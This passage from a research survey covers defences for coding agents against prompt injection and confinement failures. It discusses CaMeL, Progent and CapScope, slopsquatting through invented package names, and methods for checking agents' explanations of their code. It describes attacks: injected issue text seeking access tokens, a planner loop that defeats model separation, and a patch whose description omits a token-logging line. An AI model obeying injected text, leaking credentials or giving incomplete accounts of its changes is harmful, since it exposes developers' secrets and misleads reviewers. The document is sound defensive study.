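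To prevent this, the interpreter tags every value with its source and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they describe data, whereas CapScope's capabilities describe permitted actions. Before each tool call, a security policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of a policy that stops the agent from emailing a confidential document to an unauthorised recipient, even if the address came from injected text.

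CaMeL needs these policies as well as its two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL using the model MiMo-v2.5 with the policies turned off, and 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

*The Devil is in the Context* also found that, on the newly generated cases, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the defences tested, at 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, another of the defences, completed 90% of tasks and let through 7.5% of attacks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with only 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may represent a single attack.

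The set-up may affect how much CaMeL lowers the task success rate. Its planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it must be given the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that adding these formats to the tool descriptions was necessary for reasonable results, and describes this as a modest task that developers do once for each set of tools.

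CaMeL is harder to apply to coding because an agent fixing a bug decides what to edit after reading the error message, whereas CaMeL's planner commits to a plan without reading that message. The planner could write a program that repeatedly calls the quarantined model to choose the next action, but then untrusted text would determine the actions. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, the planner wrote such a loop for a task that told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The loop had an instruction for each tool, and with the policies off, an attacker could use it to get around the separation between the models.

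Progent, developed by Shi and colleagues, checks an agent's tool calls without changing the agent's design. A model reads the user's request and writes rules for which tools the agent may use, and with what arguments. A rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. This makes Progent more flexible than CaMeL, but it also exposes the rules to injected text. Progent therefore compares the old policy `P` with the proposed policy `P'`. If `A(P)` is the set of all tool calls that `P` allows, it accepts the change automatically only when:

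`A(P') ⊆ A(P)`

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold, checks whether the new policy allows any call the old one didn't. If it does, the change needs approval from a person or a preset rule. The check doesn't show whether the original policy was sensible, but it stops injected text from expanding that policy without that approval.

Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% in an established set of tests covering banking, Slack, travel and office work, with little effect on ordinary tasks. In another benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures there to attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so a model predicting permissions had little basis for telling them apart.

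The main results come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, so they don't measure the protection that approvals add. They mainly show that the model, GPT-4o, wrote good rules. The initial rules alone reduced the attack success rate in the first set of tests to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update step to relax its limits. The solver sends such changes for approval, so the protection depends on who approves them. Only 6% of updates needed approval in Shi and colleagues' tests, so reviewers should tire less than if they were prompted for every command. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so a perfect result with careful reviewers may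 not hold in everyday use.

Progent is easier to add to an existing coding agent than CaMeL, which requires a different architecture. It also reduces the task completion rate less, although the published tests of the two systems used different models and cases. CaMeL offers protection that Progent lacks, because it tracks where each value came from. If Progent's rules allow the agent to write to a file, they don't normally check whether the text came from the developer or a stranger.

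CaMeL and Progent also differ in when they detect that a task needs something the policy forbids. CaMeL detects this when it reaches the forbidden step, possibly after a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts, and return any violation to the planner so it can write a better plan.

### Permissions for the upload task

For the task of retrying failed uploads, CapScope might allow the agents to read the project, edit `src/upload.py` and run the upload tests. Only the patcher would hold the Write capability. The task doesn't require editing the login code, installing packages or publishing a release, so none of the agents could do these things directly.

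These permissions would also help against the hostile issue that asks for access tokens. Unlike a network filter, CapScope can distinguish reading an issue from posting a comment, because they are different commands. If the ceiling allows `gh issue view` but not `gh issue comment`, the harness refuses the post. The agent might still find a token with a search command, and the patcher could then copy it into `src/upload.py`, which it has permission to edit.

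How narrowly CapScope can set permissions depends largely on how the developer words the request. "Retry failed uploads up to three times" gives the model a good idea of which file to choose, but "Fix issue 212" gives it almost no information because the details are in the issue, which CapScope doesn't read before setting the ceiling. The predicted permissions would then have to be broad, or the developer would have to approve more access later. Progent could start with broad permissions and narrow them automatically after the agent reads the issue, but the agent would hold the broad permissions while reading text written by a stranger.

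Probably none of these systems would stop the agent from writing the line that logs the token, because permission to write to a file doesn't depend on what the new code does. Wu and colleagues' test comes closer to catching it, because the retry works without that line. But applying the test to every line of a patch would also flag comments and helpful error messages, and a reviewer would still have to decide which unnecessary lines were dangerous.

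## Whether limits on an agent also limit the code it writes

In CapScope, the agent that repairs the code can do little except write files under `src/`. Supporters of confinement would call this agent contained, because it can't delete a backup or send a token to a stranger, and its patch has no effect until somebody runs it. Software projects have long accepted patches from strangers after testing and reviewing them, so on this view an agent's patch needs no special treatment.

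Critics reply that confining an agent can merely delay the harm and move it to another machine, because whoever runs the patch carries out what the agent wrote, often with wider permissions than the agent had. For example, an agent with no network connection can still write a program that opens one on a production server.

Both sides accept that confining the agent protects the developer's machine during the session. They disagree about what happens to the code afterwards. Computer scientists encountered this problem long before coding agents existed.

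### Lampson's confined program and Thompson's compiler

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program might not do what its owner advertised, or it might leak the data to its owner. Lampson set out to prevent the leaks. One of the channels he listed was storage that the confined program writes and an unconfined program reads, "either shortly after it is written or at some later time".

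A code repository is storage of this kind, except that programs on other machines execute what they read from it. Lampson also pointed out that confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, not a property of the program itself. So the limits of a sandbox don't apply to a file written there by an agent once that file runs elsewhere. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, if a confined program calls an untrusted one, the called program must be confined too. This rule covers tests that the agent starts, but not code that a colleague starts later.

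Lampson knew of no general technical solution for programs that don't do what their owners advertised, short of certifying the program. He noted that the customer would at least have wrong outputs as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. The upload patch is the harder case because it retries uploads as promised, and its results don't show the caller that the token is now in a log.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that even careful reading of source code can miss a backdoor. He altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, so that it added a password he knew whenever it compiled the Unix login command. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he described a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. After compiling this version once,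 he could delete the alterations from the source. The compromised compiler would still turn the clean source into another compromised compiler, which would produce a compromised login command.

Thompson's argument matters most when an agent can change the tools that build or test a program, because a reviewer may then read a harmless diff and get a harmful program. Thompson proved that this is possible, but not that it is common. A margin note in an annotated copy of his lecture points to a later PhD dissertation that describes a countermeasure. Reviewers can still find faults that are in the source itself by reading the diff, such as the line that logs the token.

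### How generated code gets to run

The delay can be very short, as when an agent edits a source file and then runs tests that load and execute it. Bouras and colleagues concede that CapScope "does not make every covered effect safe". Their example is `pytest`, which imports the project's own modules. When the runner calls `pytest`, the harness checks that the runner may use the command but not what the imported code does. A patcher with no permission to run commands could therefore write a source file that runs a command, and the runner's tests would execute it. A sandbox around the whole process would limit the damage.

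Some project files, such as build scripts, editor settings and pipeline definitions, run without anyone deciding to run them. Pipeline definitions tell a server how to test and release each new version. Jha and colleagues report that highly autonomous agents edit these pipelines, along with the templates that set up cloud servers. A build server may hold release credentials that were never in the agent's sandbox. Configuration files can also be dangerous on the developer's own machine. Bouras and colleagues cite a 2025 vulnerability in Cursor in which injected text led the agent to create a configuration file that let an attacker run code remotely. GitHub requires a person to approve the workflows that Copilot's pull requests trigger, which guards against part of this problem if that person reads the changed files.

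Merged code runs in production, where it can access whatever the service can, such as customer data and live credentials. Limits on the agent can't stop the upload function from logging real tokens there, because the agent finished its work before anyone deployed the code.

### Packages that don't exist

A patch can also bring in code that neither the agent nor the developer wrote. Most programs depend on packages, which a tool downloads by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes invent plausible package names. If nobody has registered the name, installation fails and someone corrects the mistake. But neither registry reviews first-time uploads, so an attacker can publish malware under a name that models tend to invent. This attack has been called "slopsquatting" since April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*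 (2025).

An agent without network access can still cause this problem by adding the package's name to the project's list of dependencies, because the next machine that builds the project will try to install the package.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (*We Have a Package for You!*, 2025) had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples and found that 19.7% of the packages the models suggested did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. All the models came out in 2023 or 2024.

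Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were of invented packages, about the same rate as for the commercial models in the earlier study. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package.

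All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Few people seem to have tried this, since only 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, were registered over about six months. At least one of those 25 packages carried malware. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them.

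Churilov tested single answers, not agents. An agent would probably notice many of the packages it invents if it can search a registry or try an installation, but not if it can only return patches. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that retrieval, which adds relevant reference material to the prompt, cut the average rate of invented packages for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. It tested eight models, some very small.

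Checking that a package exists is not enough either. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half the names that small local models invent already exist on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes.

### Running the code under the agent's limits

One reply to the critics is to extend Lampson's transitivity rule, so that the limits on the agent also apply to the code it writes, wherever that code runs. This is practical for tests and builds, which a team can run in a container that holds no credentials and can contact only approved hosts. A malicious package might still run there, but there would be few secrets to steal and few places to send them.

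The program is harder to limit in production, because it needs permissions that the agent didn't. An uploader, for example, needs a real token and has to contact a server. The team therefore has to write separate limits for the program, and these can't prevent it from misusing the permissions it needs.

If the service has permission to write to its working folder, the upload patch leaks the token into `upload.log`. Without that permission, Python raises a new error when the function tries to open the file, and that error ends the function before any retry. The token stays out of the log, and the error message shows a developer which line caused the failure.

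### Making effects visible in a function's signature

A function's signature lists its inputs and often the type of its result. In most languages, the signature doesn't show whether the function also writes files or contacts a server. Some type systems include these effects in the signature, and the compiler rejects code with an effect its type doesn't allow.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use an experimental feature of the language Scala 3 for this purpose. One of their examples is a function that writes a file:

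```scala
def writeOutput(fs: FileSystem^) =
  val f = fs.access("OUTPUT.md")
  f.write("The answer is 42.")
```

The harness holds the capabilities in CapScope, but here a capability is an ordinary value in the program, and code can reach the file system only through that value. The `^` makes the compiler track where `fs` goes. If a function's type includes no file system capability, the function can't touch files, so a reviewer can rule out file access without reading its body. The compiler also stops a program from keeping a capability after the permission has ended, for example by storing a function that still uses it.

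Odersky and colleagues built TACIT, a system in which an agent writes short Scala programs instead of making ordinary tool calls. TACIT can wrap a secret in a type called `Classified`. The agent's code can process the wrapped value only with functions that have no effects, and printing the value gives `Classified(****)`.

The team ran 131 trials with each of two models, including hidden instructions and direct requests for secrets. No secret reached the agent's output with the wrapper, but without it Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The restrictions reduced performance only slightly on a benchmark of 300 real software issues, where MiniMax M2.5 resolved 41.7% through TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools.

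These experiments type-checked the programs through which the agent acted, not the patches it delivered. To get the same guarantee for delivered code, a team would have to write the project in a language that tracks capabilities. Odersky and colleagues consider Scala 3 the only such language ready for production. The guarantee also weakens when a program starts an external command, and it doesn't ensure that the program's results are correct.

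If the uploader were written in Scala, its signature might already include `FileSystem^`, because it has to read the file it sends. The new logging line would then leave the signature unchanged unless the types distinguished reading from writing. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a way to sort Scala's capabilities into kinds so that a type can exclude a whole kind of effect, and a team might use this to rule out writing. It would be more direct to wrap the token, so that the logging line would still run but the log would contain `Classified(****)` instead of the token.

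### Constraining the code as the model writes it

A language model writes code one token at a time, drawing each token from a list of probabilities. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, check each token before adding it to the program. For a programming language `L`, the permitted partial programs are:

`P = { s | there is some text t such that s followed by t is a program in L }`

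If the new token would take the text outside `P`, nothing written afterwards could make the program valid, so the algorithm sets that token's probability to zero and draws another. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. The check rejects `, 10)`, because it would complete the call with the wrong type, but accepts `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

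Mündler and colleagues tested type-constrained decoding, which prevents a model from generating code that breaks a language's type rules, on TypeScript with models of 2 to 34 billion parameters. It cut compilation errors by more than half. Models also produced 3.5% to 5.5% more working programs when writing new code or translating existing code.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same six models and got the opposite result for working programs. The unconstrained models did better in all 24 settings, though two of the differences were not statistically significant. For example, Qwen-2.5 32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

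Biagiola and colleagues blame the checker, which supports only part of TypeScript and so rejects some valid programs. These rejections push the model towards code to which it assigns a low probability, and the model often runs out of time or tokens. In a separate experiment with a complete set of grammar rules, constrained models outperformed unconstrained ones by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one.

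This technique doesn't restrict a program's purpose. The core language that Mündler and colleagues use is Turing-complete, so it can express any computation. A script that deletes last year's backups can pass every type check. A much narrower language, such as a query language with no delete command, could prevent some effects because it can't express them, but an agent limited to it could not do general programming.

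The line that leaks the token would therefore pass, because it is valid Python that writes text to a file, and the token is text. Constraints are better suited to catching invented packages, because software can look up whether a package name exists. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names while the model generates them. A check for existence alone would still accept a name that an attacker had registered.

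### Checking each diff against a policy

Software can also check a diff against written rules before anyone merges it. The simplest rules depend on where the change is made. A team might require a named person to approve any change to a build pipeline, and accept new dependencies only from an approved list. Such a list would exclude the lookalike packages that pass an existence check.

A location rule would allow the upload patch, because the task required editing that function. Catching the leak requires a rule about content. A ban on writing any variable called `token` to a file would catch this line, but not if the agent had named the variable `t`. A data-flow check is more robust because it follows a value through the program whatever its name. It would catch both versions, provided someone had marked the argument as secret and log files as forbidden destinations.

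Rules only cover dangers someone has anticipated. Semgrep's fixed rules, for example, missed nearly all the vulnerable functions in the test described earlier. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an AI reviewer that would examine every changed line for policy violations and logical errors, and answer the human reviewer's questions about them. A model could apply a general instruction such as "never record credentials" to cases its author hadn't foreseen. But the paper's reviewer is only a proposal, and existing AI reviewers either miss many flaws or flag a lot of harmless code.

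### What reviewers still need to know

Sandboxes, types and policies enforce decisions that someone has already made about what code may do. Code can stay within those limits and still do things that may be unacceptable, such as retrying requests to a busy server without a pause. A person has to judge whether that behaviour is acceptable, and can't do so without knowing about it.

The diff contains the information, but reviewers may not study it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports, from earlier studies, that the people who handle agents' pull requests often guide or supervise the agent instead of inspecting its code independently. It also cites evidence that agents' descriptions of their changes are associated with reviewers' engagement and merge outcomes. Gong and colleagues found that pull requests with badly mismatched descriptions took 3.5 times as long to merge. Reviewers' reliance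 on the descriptions could explain the delay, but so could other differences between the pull requests.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their diffs. But a description can closely match a diff and still omit its most important line. A reviewer who relied on the upload patch's description, for example, would not learn about the token.

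## Relying on people and other models to notice wrong explanations

The most flexible way to check an agent's description is to have someone read it alongside the code. A reader can do this in any programming language and for any kind of claim, including ones that are hard to test, such as "this version will be easier to maintain". Nobody has to write a formal specification (a statement of required behaviour in a logical language) first. Language models can do the same reading in seconds. Speed matters because, as Gong and colleagues point out, agents write descriptions without human oversight and could mislead reviewers at scale.

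The method is only as good as the reader's ability to tell a true statement about code from a false one.

### An experiment with 86 programmers

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability using postconditions, which are conditions that a function's result must meet whenever the function returns. The participants were 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with its documentation and a postcondition written in Python. For each function, participants had to assume that the function was right, decide whether the postcondition described it correctly, and rate their confidence from 0 to 5.

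The experiment used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition that a language model had written. An English comment explaining the postcondition could appear beside it, which gave five conditions:

- an exact comment, equivalent to the postcondition
- an over-specified comment, which added a requirement
- an under-specified comment, which left a requirement out
- an incorrect comment, which did both
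- no comment

One of the functions, `common`, returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. Participants saw a longer version that does the same job as this one:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
```

Participants saw one of these two postconditions, in which `ret` stands for the function's result:

```python
# Correct
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))

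# Incorrect
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The incorrect version looks plausible, but it keeps duplicates from the first list. If `l1` is `[1, 1, 2]` and `l2` is `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the postcondition compares that with `[1, 1]` and fails. About 92% of participants who saw the correct version judged it correctly, compared with 10% of those who saw the incorrect one. This was the widest gap for any function.

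Across all the functions, participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 for both kinds. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect postconditions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted who would do well.

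Exact comments brought no significant improvement over no comment, although Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help. The odds of a right answer with under-specified comments were 0.58 times the odds with exact ones. Accuracy was 54.3% with under-specified comments and 62.7% with no comment, though the researchers treat that difference as anecdotal. However, average confidence rose from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25 with an under-specified one.

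Ten more programmers then worked through five of the functions while thinking aloud. In 31 of the 50 responses, they read the English text before checking it against the code. They found it easiest to judge postconditions that they could compare with the documentation one requirement at a time. Seven of their 11 wrong answers involved intuition, such as a feeling that the postcondition looked right.

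The comments in this experiment each explained a single assertion about a short function, not a whole change. Participants judged the postconditions rather than the comments, so the results don't directly measure how often people notice a false comment. But a postcondition is a statement about what code does, so the 49% is a rough guide to how often programmers spot a false one. Kaufman and colleagues expect more complex code to make the problem worse, though a reviewer of a real change can also run the code. The harm from under-specified comments was only moderately significant (p = 0.037), so it is less certain than the gap between correct and incorrect postconditions.

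### How developers check agents' work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. The developers set limits and wrote instructions in advance, planned tasks together with the agent, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched closely, probably because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

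Developers found agents' code difficult to review because they hadn't written it. One developer spent a long time trying to understand an agent's code just to change something like a font size. When an agent fixed a problem, it might also change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to reread everything.

Many of them took shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Others accepted passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary and reasons, looking for anything odd. One developer said of code that used an unfamiliar library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar.

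Most of these shortcuts rely on the agent's own account of its work. A developer who compares a summary with the agent's stated reasons may find that they match, even if both are wrong about the code. However, one developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, and several were stricter with such code than with prototypes.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't measure how many mistakes developers missed by using the shortcuts. They regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can fully check.

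### Asking a second model to check each claim

A model doesn't get tired, and a team can require it to check every sentence. Nevo, Raz and Yorav (2025), in *Uncovering Code Insights*, describe an IBM Research tool that explains why a piece of code exists, based on the code and its history of commits, pull requests and reported issues. Before a user sees the explanation, another model judges it. Simply asking the judge for a score gave inconsistent results. The best version used two prompts:

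1. The first prompt asks whether the explanation is well formed. An explanation that repeats itself or wanders off topic fails.
2. The second prompt asks the judge to list the factual claims in the explanation, then check each one against the code and the project's records.

Writing out the claims forces the judge to consider each one separately. For example, one test explanation of a function that looks for overlapping network addresses described the wider project as a tool for creating cloud resources, when the project only analyses existing ones. A judge that scores the whole paragraph could easily miss that error.

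Nevo and colleagues tested four versions of the judge on 30 explanations they had labelled by hand. Of these, 17 were acceptable, 9 contained unsupported claims and 4 were malformed. The best version agreed with the human label 87% of the time. It found 89% of the explanations with unsupported claims and wrongly reported unsupported claims in 18% of the acceptable ones. Those percentages match 8 of 9 and 3 of 17, so one more miss would have cut the detection rate to 78%.

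The researchers also used the same 30 explanations to pick the best of the four judges, so its scores are probably higher than they would be on new explanations. To get enough bad examples, they used older models and planted some errors by hand. The results are promising, but the test is too small to show how often such a judge would catch an agent's false claims.

The judge also counts a claim as supported if the project's records back it up. Those records include old pull request descriptions, so a mistake in one could make a false claim look supported. In the upload example, the judge would find two claims, that the function retries failed uploads and that it does so up to three times. Both are true, so the description would pass.

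### Describing the code before judging it

A judge may also misread the code. *Code Comprehension then Auditing for Unsupervised LLM Evaluation* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoA, a method meant to reduce such mistakes. An explainer model first describes what the code does. A judge model then receives the original task and the description, but not the code, and decides whether the program does what the task required.

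One of their examples is a function that returns the sum and product of a list, where the product of an empty list should be 1. The code sets the product to 1 before multiplying, so it handles the empty list correctly. When a judge read the code directly, it rejected the program for having no explicit check for an empty list. CoCoA's explainer found that an empty list would give the right result, and the judge accepted the program.

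CoCoA is designed to find wrong code, but a team could adapt it to find wrong explanations. One model could describe the code without seeing the agent's pull request description, and another could look for disagreements between the two descriptions. Patel and colleagues didn't test this.

On one set of Python problems, GPT-4o-mini reached 71.5% accuracy with CoCoA at the best level of detail, compared with 66.5% for the best method that judged code directly. The F1 score, which combines the share of correct programs that a judge accepts with the share of accepted programs that are correct, rose from 46.4 to 72.6.

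The F1 gain is less impressive than it looks, because half the programs in the test were correct and a judge that accepted every program would score 66.7. On a set of competition problems, CoCoA with GPT-4o-mini scored exactly 66.7, but its accuracy was 51.2%, barely better than guessing. CoCoA accepted more programs without getting much better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. The models were small and are now old, so stronger ones might do better.

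CoCoA was less easily misled by false comments in the code than the other methods were. This is useful because an AI reviewer normally reads the agent's comments along with the code. But a short description can leave out a small bug, such as `<=` where the code needs `<`, and the judge then can't find it. More detailed descriptions, however, led judges to reject correct programs more often.

### Detecting outdated comments

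Smaller, specialised models can detect comments that a code change has made false. Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, trained one with about 220 million parameters. It receives a comment and a diff in which tags mark the text a developer added, deleted, replaced or kept. In one example, a developer changed a method to handle `AtmosphereRequest` objects, but the comment still mentioned `HttpServletRequest`. The tags help the model connect the deleted name with the outdated comment.

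The detector reached an F1 score of 93.4% on CCIBench, a cleaned collection of changes to Java projects, and 95.6% on 300 human-verified examples. *CCISolver* (2025) reports that an earlier detector scored 92.2% on the verified examples, and that general models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than specialised ones. Nguyen and colleagues' detector also outperformed three general coding models of around 7 billion parameters that they had trained for the task. Neither comparison includes the leading models of 2026.

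These high scores apply only to a narrow task. All the examples are in Java, and the researchers assume that each comment was true before the code changed. A detector like this could find old comments that an agent failed to update. It is poorly suited to checking a new pull request description, because such a description was never true of an earlier version of the code.

Documentation elsewhere in the project can also become outdated. *READU* (2026) presents an agent that starts from the latest change and searches the project's documentation for related terms. When it finds a contradiction, it reports where the documentation and the conflicting code are, so a person can compare them without searching the project.

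### Rebuilding code from its explanation

Reading can fail when the relevant behaviour is in another part of the program. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `startsWithAny`, a function in a widely used Java library. According to its documentation, the function ignored the difference between upper and lower case, but the comparison took place several function calls away and was case-sensitive. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the code and documentation were inconsistent, it usually answered no. It sometimes also answered no when asked whether they were consistent.

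Their tool, CASCADE, runs the code instead of relying on a model's verdict:

1. A model writes tests based on the function's documentation.
2. CASCADE runs the tests on the existing code. If they all pass, it reports nothing.
3. If any test fails, the model writes a new version of the function from the documentation, without seeing the old body.
4. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new version. It reports an inconsistency only if at least one test fails on the old code but passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse.

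For `startsWithAny`, one test might check whether "HELLO world!" starts with "hello". The existing function would fail, while a new version written from the documentation should pass. If both versions failed, the test would probably be wrong, so CASCADE would ignore it. This makes false alarms less likely, but CASCADE misses an inconsistency if none of its tests exposes it. In open-source projects, it found 13 inconsistencies that nobody had reported, and developers have since fixed 10 of them.

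Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, use existing tests instead. In their method, a model describes a piece of code, then writes new code from the description. If the new code behaves like the original, the description probably captured what mattered. For original code `x`, descriptions `y` and rebuilt versions `x'`, the score is:

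`RTC(x) = average of sim(x', x) over all y and x'`

Here `sim` is 1 if the rebuilt code passes all the original code's tests and 0 if it doesn't. In one example, Gemini Pro wrote three descriptions of code that keeps track of recently seen items. One left out a condition, one was accurate and one was wrong. Only the code rebuilt from the accurate description passed, so the score was 1/3.

Allamanis and colleagues designed the score to compare models, but it can also test a single explanation. Suppose a checker deletes the body of the `upload` function and asks a model to write four new versions from the explanation "Retries failed uploads up to three times". In the test, `send` always fails, so the function should call it four times, for the first attempt and three retries. If three versions pass and the other stops after three calls, the score is 0.75.

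The model might be able to guess the code without the description, so the checker repeats the exercise with an empty instruction such as "Implement this function". The lift is the original score minus the new one. If none of the four new versions retries, they all fail the test, and the lift is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75.

A vague explanation can get a perfect score when the surrounding code is enough to work out the missing code. The earlier version of `upload`, which made only one attempt, would be easy to rebuild from "Handles uploads". It would be just as easy to rebuild from the empty instruction, so the lift would be zero, a sign that the description added nothing. The lift doesn't help if the tests are weak. "Retries failed uploads" doesn't give the number of retries, but code rebuilt from it could pass a test in which the upload fails once and then succeeds.

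A false explanation can also pass if the model makes the same mistake when explaining the code and when rebuilding it. The model might misread `retries_left = 3` as allowing three attempts in total and write "Tries each upload three times". When it rebuilds the function from that sentence, it might write the same loop, making the same mistake about how many attempts the loop allows. The new code would match the original, and the false explanation would score 1.

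Allamanis and colleagues also note that a description could get a perfect score by copying the code. They limited descriptions to 128 characters in their main experiments. The Clover system adds formal specifications to this kind of comparison.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because the description may be accurate even if the rebuilding failed. DeepSeek-Coder, one of the models tested, solved 75.6% of a set of problems from the original instructions, but only 40.2% of its round trips succeeded. Part of the gap is because the original instructions included example inputs and outputs. A checker that rejected every explanation with a failed round trip would probably reject many good ones.

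### Whether a judge shares the author's mistakes

The main objection to using models as judges is that they may misread code in the same way as the model that wrote the explanation. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of false explanations. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 4% of false explanations. If they make the same mistakes, they will both miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. The developer who trusted two agents when they agreed could not tell which case applied.

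Using a different model as the judge is an obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is thin. Patel and colleagues tried every pairing of three models as explainer and judge. Their accuracy on problems in Python, C++ and Go was:

| Explainer | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Llama-3.1-8B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.2% | 63.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
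| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.4% | 58.2% | 56.1% |

If shared mistakes were the main problem, a model should have done worst when judging its own descriptions. This was clearly true only for Llama, and the difference was small. GPT-4o-mini did best when judging its own descriptions. Using a better explainer helped much more than using a different judge.

But the experiment couldn't show much about mistakes the explainer and judge share. CoCoA's judge never sees the code, so even a judge with completely different weaknesses had little chance of noticing that the explainer had misread it. A better test would have several models check explanations against the code, with each model checking some of its own explanations and some from other models.

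Using different models can also cause new errors. Allamanis and colleagues used one model for both halves of the round trip because one model's descriptions might confuse another. A team that mixes models might therefore catch more of the mistakes that a single model would make in both halves, but also reject accurate explanations more often.

Running the code is a more reliable way to get independent evidence because the result doesn't depend on how a model reads the code. Shared mistakes are still possible in CASCADE, since a model could misread the documentation in the same way when it writes the tests and the new function. That would usually cause a false alarm, which a developer could dismiss after looking at the failed test. In a round trip, a shared mistake can hide a false explanation without any warning.

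Tests can't check every claim, however. For example, they can't show why an agent chose three retries, and a second model that looked for the reason in the session log would have only the agent's own account as evidence.

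## Turning explanations into claims that tools can verify

A test shows what a program does only with the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers every input. But a tool can only prove statements written in formal logic, so a person or a program first has to translate the agent's English explanation.

### The case for programs with justifications

In August 2025, Xu and colleagues argued that a coding system should deliver a justification with every program it writes. They compare such a system to a compiler, whose output programmers routinely test. A coding system needs supervision too, partly because the same request can produce different code each time, but many people who now use these systems can't read code.

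The justification should therefore use language that those people can follow, and software should be able to check it against the code. According to Xu and colleagues, existing tools do not meet both requirements. Static analysers, which search code for known patterns of error, are fast but can express little of what a user wants a program to do. Formal verification can express it, but an expert has to write the specification and construct the proof. Comments are easy to read, but the tools that check them mostly deal with low-level details, such as whether a pointer can be null.

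One of the paper's examples is a server that should accept only `.png` files as profile pictures. The program checks the extension but saves the file even when the check fails. Based on the `if` statement, a model may generate an explanation that the code is safe because it checks the extension. The proposed tool would link that explanation to the `if` statement, trace what happens to a file that fails the check, and report the contradiction.

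Xu and colleagues would also use such requirements in training. A model would earn one reward only if its justification discussed the `.png` restriction, and another for giving consistent justifications of two programs that behave the same way. But a model could learn to earn the first reward by mentioning the restriction whether or not the code enforces it.

### Training a model to agree with a verifier

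Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried a related form of training. Their models wrote an explanation of a piece of code, followed by tagged claims about it, such as its time complexity (how its running time grows with the size of the input). A simple classifier read the model's activations over the explanation and predicted the correct claims. Training combined the usual goal of predicting text, a term for the tagged claims and a term for the classifier:

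`L = L_text + λ₁ · L_claim + λ₂ · L_consistency`

The last term is small when the classifier can recover the correct claims from the activations. With this training, the classifier's accuracy averaged 98.6% across 12 kinds of claim, compared with 28.6% without it.

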